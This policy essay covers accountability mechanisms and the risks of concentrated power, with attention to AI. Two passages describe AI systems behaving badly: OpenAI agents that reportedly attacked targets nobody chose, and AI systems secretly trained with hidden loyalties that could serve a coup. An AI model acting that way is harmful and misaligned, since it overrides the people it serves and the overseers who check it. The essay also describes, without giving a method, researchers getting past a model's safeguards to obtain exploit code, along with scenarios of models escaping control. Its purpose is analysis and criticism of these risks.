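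Sunset clauses could also apply to authority that people delegate to AI systems. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that some AI systems have become centres of power in their own right, since these systems screen job applicants and decide on loans with little human involvement. They want checks and balances to cover such systems as well as states and companies. One natural check would be a fixed term, like that of a public office, after which the delegation would lapse unless a human institution renewed it.

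It is difficult to keep refusal possible. If an agency lets an AI system handle all its benefit claims for four years, the staff who used to do the work will have left, and the agency will renew because it has no alternative. To be able to refuse, it would need to keep some trained staff and occasionally run part of the service without the system. Automatic renewal is a further problem in software. Programs' access permissions often expire within hours, but another program commonly renews them automatically. For an AI agent with such a permission, r is 1 until somebody intervenes.

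### Waiting out a temporary limit

Rivals may spend a temporary limit preparing to race once it expires. Suppose governments cap the size of AI training runs for two years but let companies keep buying chips, and the stock of chips doubles every year. When the cap ends, developers will have four times as much hardware as when it began. The limit would have allowed two years of safety work, but the size of training runs could then jump suddenly. Loosening the cap in steps or limiting how many chips companies accumulate would make the jump smaller. Plan A goes further by requiring the parties to destroy the computing power they have added.

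The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited the country's centrifuges for ten years and its enrichment level and uranium stockpile for 15, while Iran's promise never to seek nuclear weapons had no end date. Critics objected that Iran could comply, wait, and then legally build an enrichment industry that would put it weeks from a bomb. Supporters replied that more than a decade of limits was valuable in itself, and that inspections and the permanent promise would outlast them. The United States left the agreement in 2018, so nobody found out whether Iran would have waited for the limits to expire.

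Temporary agreements between states also end more easily than temporary laws, because each important party usually has to agree to renew them. If the United States and China each had an independent 90 per cent chance of renewing a five-year deal whenever it expired, the chance that both would renew it would be 81 per cent. The deal would last 26 years on average, compared with 50 if only one of them had to decide. With ten such parties, the average would fall to under eight years.

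A permanent agreement avoids this, but its members lose the leverage that a renewal deadline gives them. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty's first term ran out in 1995, its members had to decide whether to extend it. States without nuclear weapons used the deadline to obtain new commitments on disarmament and on a nuclear-free Middle East, and then agreed to make the treaty permanent. They have had much less leverage since, and the nuclear powers have kept their weapons.

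## How can those who hold the controls be called to account?

Lawmakers who vote every few years on whether to renew a power need to know how officials use it between votes, and someone must be able to stop an abuse before the next vote. Accountability requires those who hold power to disclose their acts and justify them to a body that can impose consequences, three elements that the political scientist Mark Bovens calls disclosure, justification and sanction.

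Many mechanisms supply only one or two of these. A leaked memo reveals what an agency did but doesn't oblige anyone to explain it. An official can be made to explain a decision at a hearing and still keep the job. Each part also needs an overseer who knows the subject well enough to notice a missing document or a bad excuse.

### What keeps a central bank answerable

Central banks hold a great deal of delegated power but still answer for it. Governments let them set interest rates because politicians are tempted to keep rates low before elections. In return, the banks publish minutes, their heads testify to legislators, and politicians choose the next heads. The governor of the Bank of England must also write a public letter to the finance minister whenever inflation is more than one percentage point above or below its target.

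Legislators can oversee a central bank without being able to do its job. Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that legislators can see whether inflation is on target, and that staff economists help them judge the bank's explanations. One part of accountability can also make up for another, so a bank whose reasoning is obscure may still face hard questions and get a new governor.

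Rost then considers an AI system far more capable than its overseers, and argues that all three parts would fail together. The overseers could not follow its reasons, test its excuses or be sure that a penalty would work. The case is hypothetical, but overseers already face a milder version of the problem with people who control catastrophic technologies, because no monthly figure shows how well those people are doing.

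Suppose a good regulator leaves a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year and a bad one leaves 10 per cent. The good one has about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a disaster, and the bad one still has about a 35 per cent chance. A decade without a disaster is therefore only weak evidence of good regulation. Overseers have to examine near misses, test results and individual decisions instead, which takes much more access and expertise than judging a central bank by the inflation rate.

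### The record on Section 702

American surveillance is the best-documented test of such oversight. Four bodies have watched over Section 702, the power to collect foreigners' messages.

| Overseer | What it sees | What it can do | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Proposed procedures and reported violations | Refuse approval or demand changes | Nobody in the agencies; its members are judges with life tenure |
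| Congressional intelligence committees | Classified briefings | Change the law or let it lapse | Voters and party leaders |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Classified files | Publish findings and advice | The president, in practice |
| FBI internal audit office (until 2025) | Agents' searches | Report to managers | The FBI director |

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court usually hears only the government's side, although since 2015 it has been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue against it. The court learns of most violations from Justice Department audits of FBI searches. In 2018 it rejected the FBI's search procedures, partly because agents did not record which searches concerned Americans. An appeals court agreed in 2019, and the FBI had to change the procedures.

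Even so, abuses continued. A ruling from April 2022, which became public 13 months later, recorded about 278,000 improper FBI searches. Agents had looked up people arrested during the protests after George Floyd's murder, suspects in the Capitol riot of January 2021, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

From 2021 the FBI changed its software so that agents no longer searched Section 702 data by default. It also required written reasons and a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. In 2024 Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve almost every search for an American's data. The government's published counts, for years that end in November, fell steeply:

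| Year | FBI searches for Americans' data |
|---|---|
| 2021 | About 2,965,000 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |

That 99.8 per cent fall overstates the improvement. About 1.9 million of the 2021 searches came from one investigation into foreign hackers. In 2024 Justice Department lawyers learned of a tool that let FBI staff filter collected messages by participant without logging a search, so the later counts are too low by an unknown amount.

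The share of searches that broke the rules also fell, though less sharply. An internal FBI audit found that 82 per cent of searches complied before the first reforms and 96 per cent afterwards. If 4 per cent of the 2022 searches were improper, that is still nearly 4,800 searches.

Oversight did change behaviour, but slowly. It worked best where disclosure was backed by a credible sanction, namely the court's power to withhold approval and Congress's power to withhold renewal. It helped individuals much less. In a ruling published in January 2025, a federal judge in New York held that the FBI had violated a terrorism defendant's constitutional rights by searching for his messages without a warrant, but still let prosecutors keep the evidence.

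### Overseers whom the overseen can dismiss

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats and access to secret files, but it cannot issue binding orders. In 2023 its three Democratic members recommended requiring court approval for the FBI's access to Americans' messages. Its two Republican members disagreed, and Congress did not adopt the recommendation.

In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democrats, leaving one member on a board that needs three for a quorum. Two of the dismissed members sued, and in May a federal judge ruled their removal unlawful because Congress had designed the board to be independent. An appeals court suspended the ruling in July, so they stayed out. Also in 2025, FBI director Kash Patel closed the bureau's internal audit office and moved its work to another division.

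Neither step has produced a documented surge in improper searches. But the board and the audit office were two of the places where evidence of a surge would have appeared, so its absence is less reassuring than before. The surveillance court, whose judges the president can't dismiss, kept working throughout, but it still depends on the Justice Department to report violations.

Supporters of the removals argue that voters elect a president to run the executive branch, and that an official whom nobody can dismiss is not accountable either. This is a fair point about regulators who make binding rules, but a weaker one about a board that can only investigate and publish, because the president can ignore it. An overseer can also answer to somebody other than the people it oversees. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, serves a 15-year term,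 and the president acting alone can't remove them.

### The halt of Claude Fable

In June 2026 the US government imposed its most drastic sanction yet on an AI developer, and gave almost no public explanation. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

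The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said that much weaker models could do the same. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) reports the opposing account of David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said that the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

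It may have been impossible to stop a model from finding security weaknesses in code without also stopping it from repairing them. Mowshowitz argued in *AI #173* that the two skills can't be separated, because a model must be able to find a weakness before it can repair it.

The legal basis was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that officials had often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular customers in China, but that a ban on every foreign national was unprecedented.

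The provisions Commerce cited fit the case poorly. One covers military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter restricted all foreigners and named no such use. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that typing a question into a model exports anything, because the user never receives the model. Commerce could reply that users can collect enough answers to train a rival model. But the same regulations exclude finished software from the rule on releases to foreigners, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

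At a House hearing in July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that no interagency review had taken place before the letter went out and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). An ordinary licence application also goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

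The halt ended through private negotiation. Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though the filter also refused more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models, and staff to help test them. A few days before the controls were lifted, Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy officials. The firm Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the order before a judge had ruled on it.

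Officials sometimes need to act within hours, and publishing the details of a working attack could help criminals, but they can withhold those details from the public and still show them to a judge. Surveillance officials must explain classified programmes to a court, whereas Commerce didn't have to explain this order to anyone in advance. The government was in a separate legal fight with Anthropic over the company's refusal to allow some military uses, and an independent review would have helped to settle whether that dispute had influenced the order.

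The episode gave the government something close to a licensing power without a licensing law. Ten days before the letter, an executive order had set up a voluntary system for testing models before release. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* notes that the order expressly avoided creating a mandatory one. Kessler told the House hearing that companies now knew the government had tools to limit a model if they did not follow the voluntary system.

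War on the Rocks proposes that Congress separate the body that evaluates models from the power to act on its findings. The government would have to put its reasons in writing, keep any restriction proportionate and within strict time limits, and defend it in court. If officials could act first but had to go before a judge within a few days, the design would keep most of the speed of the June letter and add the justification the letter lacked.

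### A company drafts the law

Anthropic had itself asked for a power to block dangerous models. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that on 10 June, two days before the letter arrived, Amodei called for compulsory third-party testing. In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress.

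According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Outside evaluators would examine the companies periodically and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

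Commerce could not then stop the model on its own. It would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to Commerce or to the evaluators, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The court would have to weigh the harm that a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

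The 50-person threshold drew most of the public anger. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports complaints that technology firms were dictating acceptable body counts. The number is less troubling than the word "imminent" in the same test. California's AI safety law uses similar figures, and a catastrophic technology would far exceed them. But a model with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million people has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths, and a judge might well find that such a risk was not imminent.

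The evaluators were a second weak point. Companies could pay them, provided the fee did not depend on the result, and evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest because banks paid them to rate the banks' own products. The rival FRONTIER Act, which two representatives introduced in July with support from both parties, would set standards for evaluators and license them.

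The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI and stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. Commerce could not have set new safety standards later, so only another Act of Congress could have strengthened the rules. In June Anthropic had said that Congress should override state law only if the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's published framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

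Anthropic's spokesperson said that the bill reflected proposals the company had promoted openly since June. Hashim says it has good provisions on security and on models that escape control. Having just lost its main product for 18 days, the company also had an understandable reason to want a judge involved. But the draft, a response to an order that had needed almost no justification, demanded so much justification that officials might be unable to stop a dangerous model in time. After the criticism, the company said it would revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

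Companies have technical knowledge that legislators need, so banning them from proposing laws would do little good. Publishing their drafts would do more, because people who understand the subject could criticise them, as they did within days of this draft's leak.

### Evaluators and their access

Disclosure is more useful when someone outside the company can check it. In June Anthropic reported that the Commerce Department's testing centre had tested Fable's safeguards before and after the new filter and agreed that they were extremely strong. The company also promised to tell officials about serious new ways to get around its safeguards and to let them test each fix.

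Companies have a fair reason to withhold some details, because a full report could help attackers or competitors. But if a company decides what to remove, readers may get a conclusion without the evidence for it. For example, Anthropic's statement gave the government's verdict on the safeguards without describing the government's tests.

Testers whom an AI company admits voluntarily are in a weaker position than bank examiners. A bank cannot turn away its examiners, who work for an authority that can fine it or remove its managers. An AI company that stopped cooperating with its testers would attract suspicion, but it might prefer that to a damaging report. A law could require large developers to admit evaluators chosen by a public body, and require that the unredacted report go to a regulator.

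According to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, the Illinois legislature passed a bill this year, SB 315, that requires outside audits of whether the largest AI developers follow their own safety policies. This is a small step towards accountability. The audits can catch a company that breaks its policy, but they would pass a company whose policy requires very little.

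### Employees who speak up

Evaluators often depend on employees to tell them where to look, and employees who could lose their jobs for talking have a strong reason to keep quiet.

Since January 2026, California's AI safety law, SB 53, has barred large AI developers from punishing staff who work on serious safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager able to deal with it. These developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law does not protect an engineer on an unrelated team who happens to find a problem, nor does it protect reports to outside evaluators.

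Congress could extend such protection nationally. According to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, the Great American AI Act, a June draft that the FRONTIER Act grew out of, included it. A bill that overrode state laws without similar provisions could leave employees with less protection than they have now.

Legal protection also works slowly. An employee who wins a retaliation case after two years may recover lost pay but rarely gets their career back. Rewards can help make up for this. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects in large cases. A similar scheme for AI would first need a law with large penalties.

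### Liability as decentralised restraint

Regulators, boards and evaluators all depend on someone appointing them. Anyone who suffers harm can sue without being appointed, and no president can dismiss them. A lawsuit can supply all three parts of accountability, because the defendant must hand over documents, explain its conduct and pay damages if it loses.

This is why Buterin ranks liability ahead of his scheme for pausing the world's AI chips. In *d/acc* he also argues that it ages better than detailed rules. A vetoed Californian bill of 2024 applied to models that cost over $100 million to train, and within months a Chinese company had trained a leading model for a reported $6 million. He considers four groups who could pay:

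- Users decide what an AI system does, so making them liable would push the market towards tools that follow human instructions closely. It would also give companies less reason to restrict access or monitor customers.
- Deployers offer AI as a service and usually have more money than their users.
- Developers build the systems and can make them safer. Buterin suggests that a company which keeps control of its product should have to use part of that control for public purposes.
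- Owners of equipment that an AI system hijacks would be liable if it used their machines to do catastrophic harm. This would give every laboratory and data centre a reason to improve its security.

User liability works poorly when nobody intended the harm, as when OpenAI's agents attacked targets that no one had chosen. Buterin accepts that many users are poor or anonymous, but argues that a developer's average customer is neither and would demand safe products. The fourth idea, holding the owners of hacked computers liable, is the most original and the harshest, because a hospital whose old computers were hacked would be both victim and defendant. Limiting liability to owners who ignored known security flaws would keep much of the incentive to secure computers without punishing bad luck.

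Liability fails when the damage exceeds what the defendant owns. Suppose a precaution lowers the yearly chance of a disaster by Δp, the disaster would cost H, and the company has assets of A. Then:

Worth spending for society = Δp × H

Worth spending for the company = Δp × A, if A is smaller than H

If a disaster would cost $10 trillion and a precaution would cut its yearly chance from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent, society should be willing to pay up to $10 billion a year for the precaution. A company with $500 billion would gain only $500 million a year from the precaution, because the company cannot lose more than it has. Lawsuits would also be of little use if the disaster destroyed the courts.

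Compulsory insurance only partly closes this gap. American nuclear operators carry $500 million of cover for each site and share an industry pool, which together provide about $16 billion. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 cost well over $100 billion, and the Japanese government had to rescue the company that ran the plant. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic, so that companies pay for the risk while they still can. This depends on a smaller accident happening before a catastrophe, and on a judge or jury estimating how close that accident came to being one.

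Buterin also acknowledges that liability does not apply to militaries. American law lets people sue the government for some kinds of negligence, but not over combat or many policy decisions, and it protects contractors who build equipment to the government's specifications. Officials can ask a court to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets, which sometimes ends the case.

### Votes before the government deploys AI

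Legislatures could provide some accountability by voting on major government uses of AI before they begin. An agency would have to publish what a system is for, what data it uses, how it performed in tests and who can switch it off. The agency could not use the system unless the legislature approved it. The vote would matter most for systems that replace officials who might refuse an unlawful order.

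A 2021 California law requires elected local bodies to approve the police's use of military equipment and to review it every year. In November 2022, San Francisco's supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police robots kill with explosives in extreme cases. Residents protested, and the supervisors reversed the decision a week later. Without the required vote, the public might have learned of the policy only after a robot had killed someone.

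Approval can also become routine. Germany's parliament must approve armed missions abroad and has hardly ever refused one, although governments may avoid proposing missions they expect it to reject. A legislature whose majority supports the executive will tend to approve the executive's proposals on AI just as routinely.

Fixed limits would be harder to set aside without scrutiny. In March 2026 Senator Adam Schiff was drafting restrictions on AI in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). A law could prohibit the worst uses and require a vote on other major ones.

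The difficult part is defining "major". If every software purchase needed a vote, legislators would approve them in bundles without reading them, while a threshold based on cost would miss a cheap system that monitors millions of people. It would be better to require a vote based on what a system can do, such as use force, search private messages or decide who receives benefits. In an emergency, an agency could start using a system at once, but would have to stop after 60 days unless the legislature approved it. A committee with security clearance could examine secret systems, though its members couldn't tell the public about their concerns.

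Legislators would also need advice from someone other than the agency and the company selling the system. Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment until 1995, when it stopped funding the office to save about $20 million a year.

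## How could limited controls still end in centralised power?

A legislature can approve a power for one danger and find years later that it has grown into something nobody voted for. Inspectors, keyholders and chip registries are supposed to restrain a dangerous technology without putting one authority in charge. Critics think they lead there anyway, and their argument has four steps:

1. Restraint needs enforcement, because some people will not comply voluntarily.
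2. Enforcement needs information about what people are doing and the power to stop them.
3. That information and power outlast the danger that justified them.
4. Limited designs therefore drift towards central control.

Step 1 holds only for some technologies. Biologists paused recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 without enforcement. But voluntary restraint by nearly everyone is not enough if a single breach could devastate the world.

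There is more disagreement about how much information enforcement needs. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, the blogger thedavidsj argues that controlling AI requires far more intrusion than controlling nuclear energy. Large quantities of uranium are used mainly for bombs and electricity, so inspectors can monitor the uranium without monitoring everyone who uses the electricity. AI chips are themselves general-purpose, so controlling them tightly means examining what all kinds of people are computing. The blogger, who advised the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a technical way to detect only the dangerous uses and protect everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

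This objection is strong against rules about what a chip computes but much weaker against rules about who owns a large cluster, because a registry of data centres need not record anything about their users. thedavidsj also accepts some export controls and identity checks on buyers.

A power can last a long time and stay small, so step 4 does not follow from step 3. The IAEA has existed since 1957 and still cannot inspect a country that refuses to let it in. Rival states can also keep their powers separate for decades. The critics therefore have to show how a lasting power grows or becomes more concentrated.

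### The ratchet effect

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of how government powers grow. In a crisis, the public demands action and the government expands. It often issues orders instead of raising taxes, which hides the cost. Afterwards it shrinks, but not to its earlier size, because new agencies have staff and clients, courts have accepted new precedents, and people have got used to the change. For example, the top rate of American income tax rose from 7 per cent before the First World War to 77 per cent in 1918, and never fell below 24 per cent in the 1920s.

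Small expansions that remain after each crisis can add up. If each crisis tripled an agency's budget and the agency then gave back four-fifths of the increase, five crises would leave it with more than five times its original budget. Governments can also use old emergency powers in a new crisis. In 1917 Congress gave the president wartime control over some financial transactions, and Franklin Roosevelt relied on that law in March 1933, in peacetime, to close every bank in the country.

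But crises explain less of the growth of government than this suggests. Sweden fought in neither world war, yet its public spending rose from about 10 per cent of the economy before 1914 to about 60 per cent in 1980, nearly twice the American share. Some emergency powers also disappear completely. The United States dropped most of its wartime price controls in 1946. Britain introduced compulsory identity cards in 1939 for conscription, security and rationing, and 39 government bodies were using the records by 1950. After a motorist, Clarence Willcock, refused to show his card to a policeman, senior judges criticised the police for routinely demanding cards, and the government abolished the cards in 1952.

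Price controls and identity cards annoyed ordinary people every day. Powers that few people notice may last longer, although a handful of cases can't prove it. To reassure readers about Plan A, Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that almost nobody noticed the American chip rules of January 2026. The burden on the public was evidently light, but this is less comforting if such powers do last longer. Few voters will ever demand an end to rules they haven't noticed.

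### Function creep

Britain's identity cards are also an example of function creep, the gradual expansion of a power or system beyond the purpose that justified it. A more recent case is TraceTogether, Singapore's covid contact-tracing app. In June 2020 a minister promised that the government would use the data only for contact tracing. In January 2021 the government told parliament that the police could demand the data for criminal investigations, and it emerged that they had already done so in a murder case. After a public outcry, parliament limited police access to investigations of seven categories of serious crime.

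Nobody in this story needed bad motives. Once data exist, reusing them is easy, and the first new use is often one that most people support. Companies face the same pressure. In February 2026 a gunman killed eight people in Canada. OpenAI had banned his ChatGPT account months earlier because of violent posts, and about a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police, but the company decided not to. After the killings, Alexander's essay recounts, Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI's executives to discuss when they should pass content to the police. OpenAI had built its monitoring to enforce its own rules, and was now under pressure to use it to tip off the police.

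Technical limits resist function creep better than promises do. Apple and Google designed a rival contact-tracing system in which phones could warn their owners without giving the authorities a list of whom anyone had met, so the police could request much less data. Similarly, officials could not easily turn a device that reports only a chip's location into one that reads users' conversations, unless somebody can change its software remotely.

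### Capture by the largest firms

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to restrain the railways. Five years later the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a client not to seek the commission's abolition, because it satisfied the public while its supervision was "almost entirely nominal". In 1935 Congress extended the commission's authority to lorries, with the railways' support. New haulage companies then had to show that the public needed their services, and established companies could object to their applications.

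AI rules could favour large companies even if regulators were honest. Suppose licensing and audits cost each developer $20 million a year. That is 0.02 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $100 billion, and 20 per cent for one that takes in $100 million. Exempting small developers helps, but it also gives them a reason to stay small. A government can direct three or four licensed companies much more easily than hundreds, so concentration in the industry can lead to political control.

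Capture isn't always permanent. Congress opened the haulage industry to competition in 1980, over the objections of the main trucking association and the drivers' union, and abolished the commission in 1995. But newcomers had faced barriers for 45 years before the 1980 reform, and in AI an advantage of a few years might be decisive.

### Exempting the army

Governments usually exempt their own armed forces from technology laws. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Buterin designed his all-or-nothing signatures to prevent such exemptions.

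A military exemption matters more if the law holds everyone else back. Suppose a government froze the computing power available for civilian AI while the army's doubled every year. If the two started equal, the army would have 32 times as much after five years. Journalists, courts and opposition parties would have no comparable AI to help them detect or resist abuse.

Defenders of military exemptions reply that armed forces must be able to deter enemies who ignore the limits. This is a good reason to exempt some systems, such as missile defences, but not the surveillance of citizens or the use of force against them.

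Agreements between rivals should be better than domestic laws at restricting militaries, because each side is mainly worried about the other's armed forces. New START, for instance, limited US and Russian nuclear forces. Two governments could still agree to exempt both their militaries from an AI deal, which would suit their generals but leave their citizens worse protected than before.

### Adopting half a plan

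A careful proposal often pairs a power with a safeguard, but lawmakers can adopt one without the other. Alexander concedes this risk for Plan A. The plan's ban on new open-weight models concentrates power. To spread power, the plan also requires companies to publish their research, so that others with enough computing power could build something comparable. Plan A's creators expect that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power. A less idealistic government could pass the ban without the publication rule.

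Alexander also doubts that publication would protect users even if the law required it. Americans who disliked their government's restrictions could struggle to switch to a foreign model because, he writes, foreign companies comply when the US government orders them to block American users. Some people could get round the block with software that disguises their location, but they would mainly be those with technical skills.

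Something like partial adoption may already have begun. The January rules, part of a policy of selling some chips to China, require chipmakers to have an independent laboratory confirm the chips' performance and to certify the physical security of their customers' customers. The rules did not come with a requirement to publish AI research. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an older warning about partial adoption, because inspections of states without nuclear weapons became routine while the nuclear powers kept their arsenals.

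Lawmakers can make partial adoption harder by writing the ban so that it takes effect only after companies have started publishing, and lapses if they stop. A later legislature could still remove the condition, but it would have to do so openly.

### Seizing a finished system

Trustworthy people may build a control system and then lose it to others through an election or a war. Bostrom calls this danger "turnkey totalitarianism". Before the Second World War, Dutch officials kept unusually thorough population registers that recorded religion. After the German invasion of 1940, the occupiers used these registers, along with a new compulsory registration of Jews, to find people to deport. About three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with about 40 per cent in Belgium and a quarter in France. Historians also cite other causes, including the type of occupation government,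 but the registers clearly helped. In March 1943, resistance members set fire to the Amsterdam registry and destroyed part of it.

A list of data centres would be far less useful to a persecutor than a list of people. But if hospitals, banks and newspapers all depend on AI, whoever took over the office that held an off-switch could threaten to cut off any of them. This is a good reason to keep some of the keys to the switch abroad or with courts, and to avoid collecting information about individuals that the limit does not require. thedavidsj thinks it especially unwise to create such powers now, when many democracies are weakening, because politicians are more likely to use them to lock in their own rule.

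### When a coup needs fewer people

Someone who seizes a control system has always needed other people to operate it. Coups and other seizures of power also depend on soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse, stall or warn the public. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Within three hours, lawmakers had got into the building and voted 190 to 0 against martial law. The court that later removed Yoon credited citizens who resisted, and soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check by making such people unnecessary.

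A simple model shows why numbers matter. Suppose each person whom a plot needs has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrecking it by refusing or talking. Then:

Chance that a plot needing 500 people survives = 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

Chance that a plot needing 10 people survives = 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

People deciding whether to join a coup watch what others do, so their refusals are not independent, and some coups succeed with thousands of participants. But replacing most of those participants with obedient machines would surely help the plotters.

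Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could centralise power. A head of state or company could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to one person instead of to the law. A developer could train hidden loyalties into systems that others, including the army, later adopt. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

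Restricting a dangerous model to a few approved users keeps it from terrorists, but it could also centralise power by giving those users an advantage over everyone who might need to stop them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing access among several independent institutions, auditing models for hidden loyalties, and training AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. In a government, sharing access could mean giving courts and the legislature AI as capable as the executive's.

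AI might also make coups harder. Every copy of a model has the same training, so a developer that taught one copy to refuse unlawful orders would have taught them all. No army can do this with its soldiers. A plotter would also have to trust the AI to hand over power afterwards. But because the copies share their training, someone who secretly altered the model could change the loyalty of a whole automated army at once. Whether AI makes coups harder or easier depends on who controls the training and who can check it.

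### Thiel's warning

The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded the data-analytics company Palantir, thinks that fear of catastrophe is the most likely path to a one-world state. He puts this in Christian terms, in which the Antichrist is a false saviour who rules the world shortly before its end and Armageddon is the final battle. In an October 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, he discussed two stories from the early 1900s in which the Antichrist wins power through hypnotic speeches. He considers this a plot hole, and thinks the atomic bomb provides the missing explanation, because people who are frightened enough of Armageddon will submit to whoever promises "peace and safety".

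A 1946 film about atomic energy presented the choice as "one world or none". *Voyages to the End of the World*, a 2025 essay by Thiel and Sam Wolfe in First Things, rephrases this as "Antichrist or Armageddon?" and answers "Neither". The wording matters to Thiel because "one world or none" has only one acceptable answer, whereas people given two plainly terrible options will look for a third.

Thiel does not deny that nuclear weapons and AI are dangerous, but he argues that everybody already worries about them, while hardly anyone worries about a world tyranny, because a world government looks like the solution. Stopping anyone anywhere from building a dangerous AI could mean monitoring every keystroke. Nobody could emigrate from a world state, so he expects very high taxes and compares the result to an East Germany with no outside world to escape to. The world state might also fail at its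 main task of controlling AI. He thinks halting growth would be dangerous too, because people who can gain only at one another's expense become nastier and more willing to accept an autocrat.

Fear has enlarged many national governments but has never yet created a world government, so history supports only part of Thiel's mechanism. The September 2001 attacks led to the PATRIOT Act, and in 1933 Hitler's government suspended civil liberties the day after the Reichstag fire. But the Baruch Plan failed even though fear of the bomb was intense in 1946. First Things treats President Kennedy's speech on world peace in June 1963, months after the Cuban missile crisis, as a revival of the one-world idea, but a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow and a partial ban on nuclear tests followed instead. Thiel's mechanism is therefore a better warning about national governments, such as those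 of the United States and China, than about the United Nations.

According to The Washington Stand, Thiel told the columnist Ross Douthat in an interview that the Antichrist would take over by talking constantly about existential risk and the need to regulate. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, objects that this Antichrist looks just like the people who want to regulate Thiel, and that the theory shuts down debate, since nobody can calmly discuss whether a rule is well designed if its supporters are serving ultimate evil. The Jesuit writer Antonio Spadaro makes a similar complaint in Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel in Rome*, saying that in this scheme whoever slows technology down prepares the way for the Antichrist and whoever speeds it up resists him.

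Lichtenberg overstates one piece of evidence. The essay he was discussing, *The Pope and the Antichrist* in First Things, is mostly about Pope Benedict XVI's beliefs about the end times and makes no argument about AI regulation. Thiel's business interests are a reason to check his argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

A better objection is that a tyrant could buy the means of control from private companies. The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* recounts that Douthat suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist might use the tools Thiel is building. Bove (2026), in *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome*, reports that the Italian Catholic newspaper *Avvenire* responded to Thiel's 2026 lectures there by saying that his own vision puts an elite in charge of monitoring humanity. Surveillance technology can spread without a treaty or regulator, and Thiel's hope for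 "new technologies, and strange new possibilities" offers no way to stop it.

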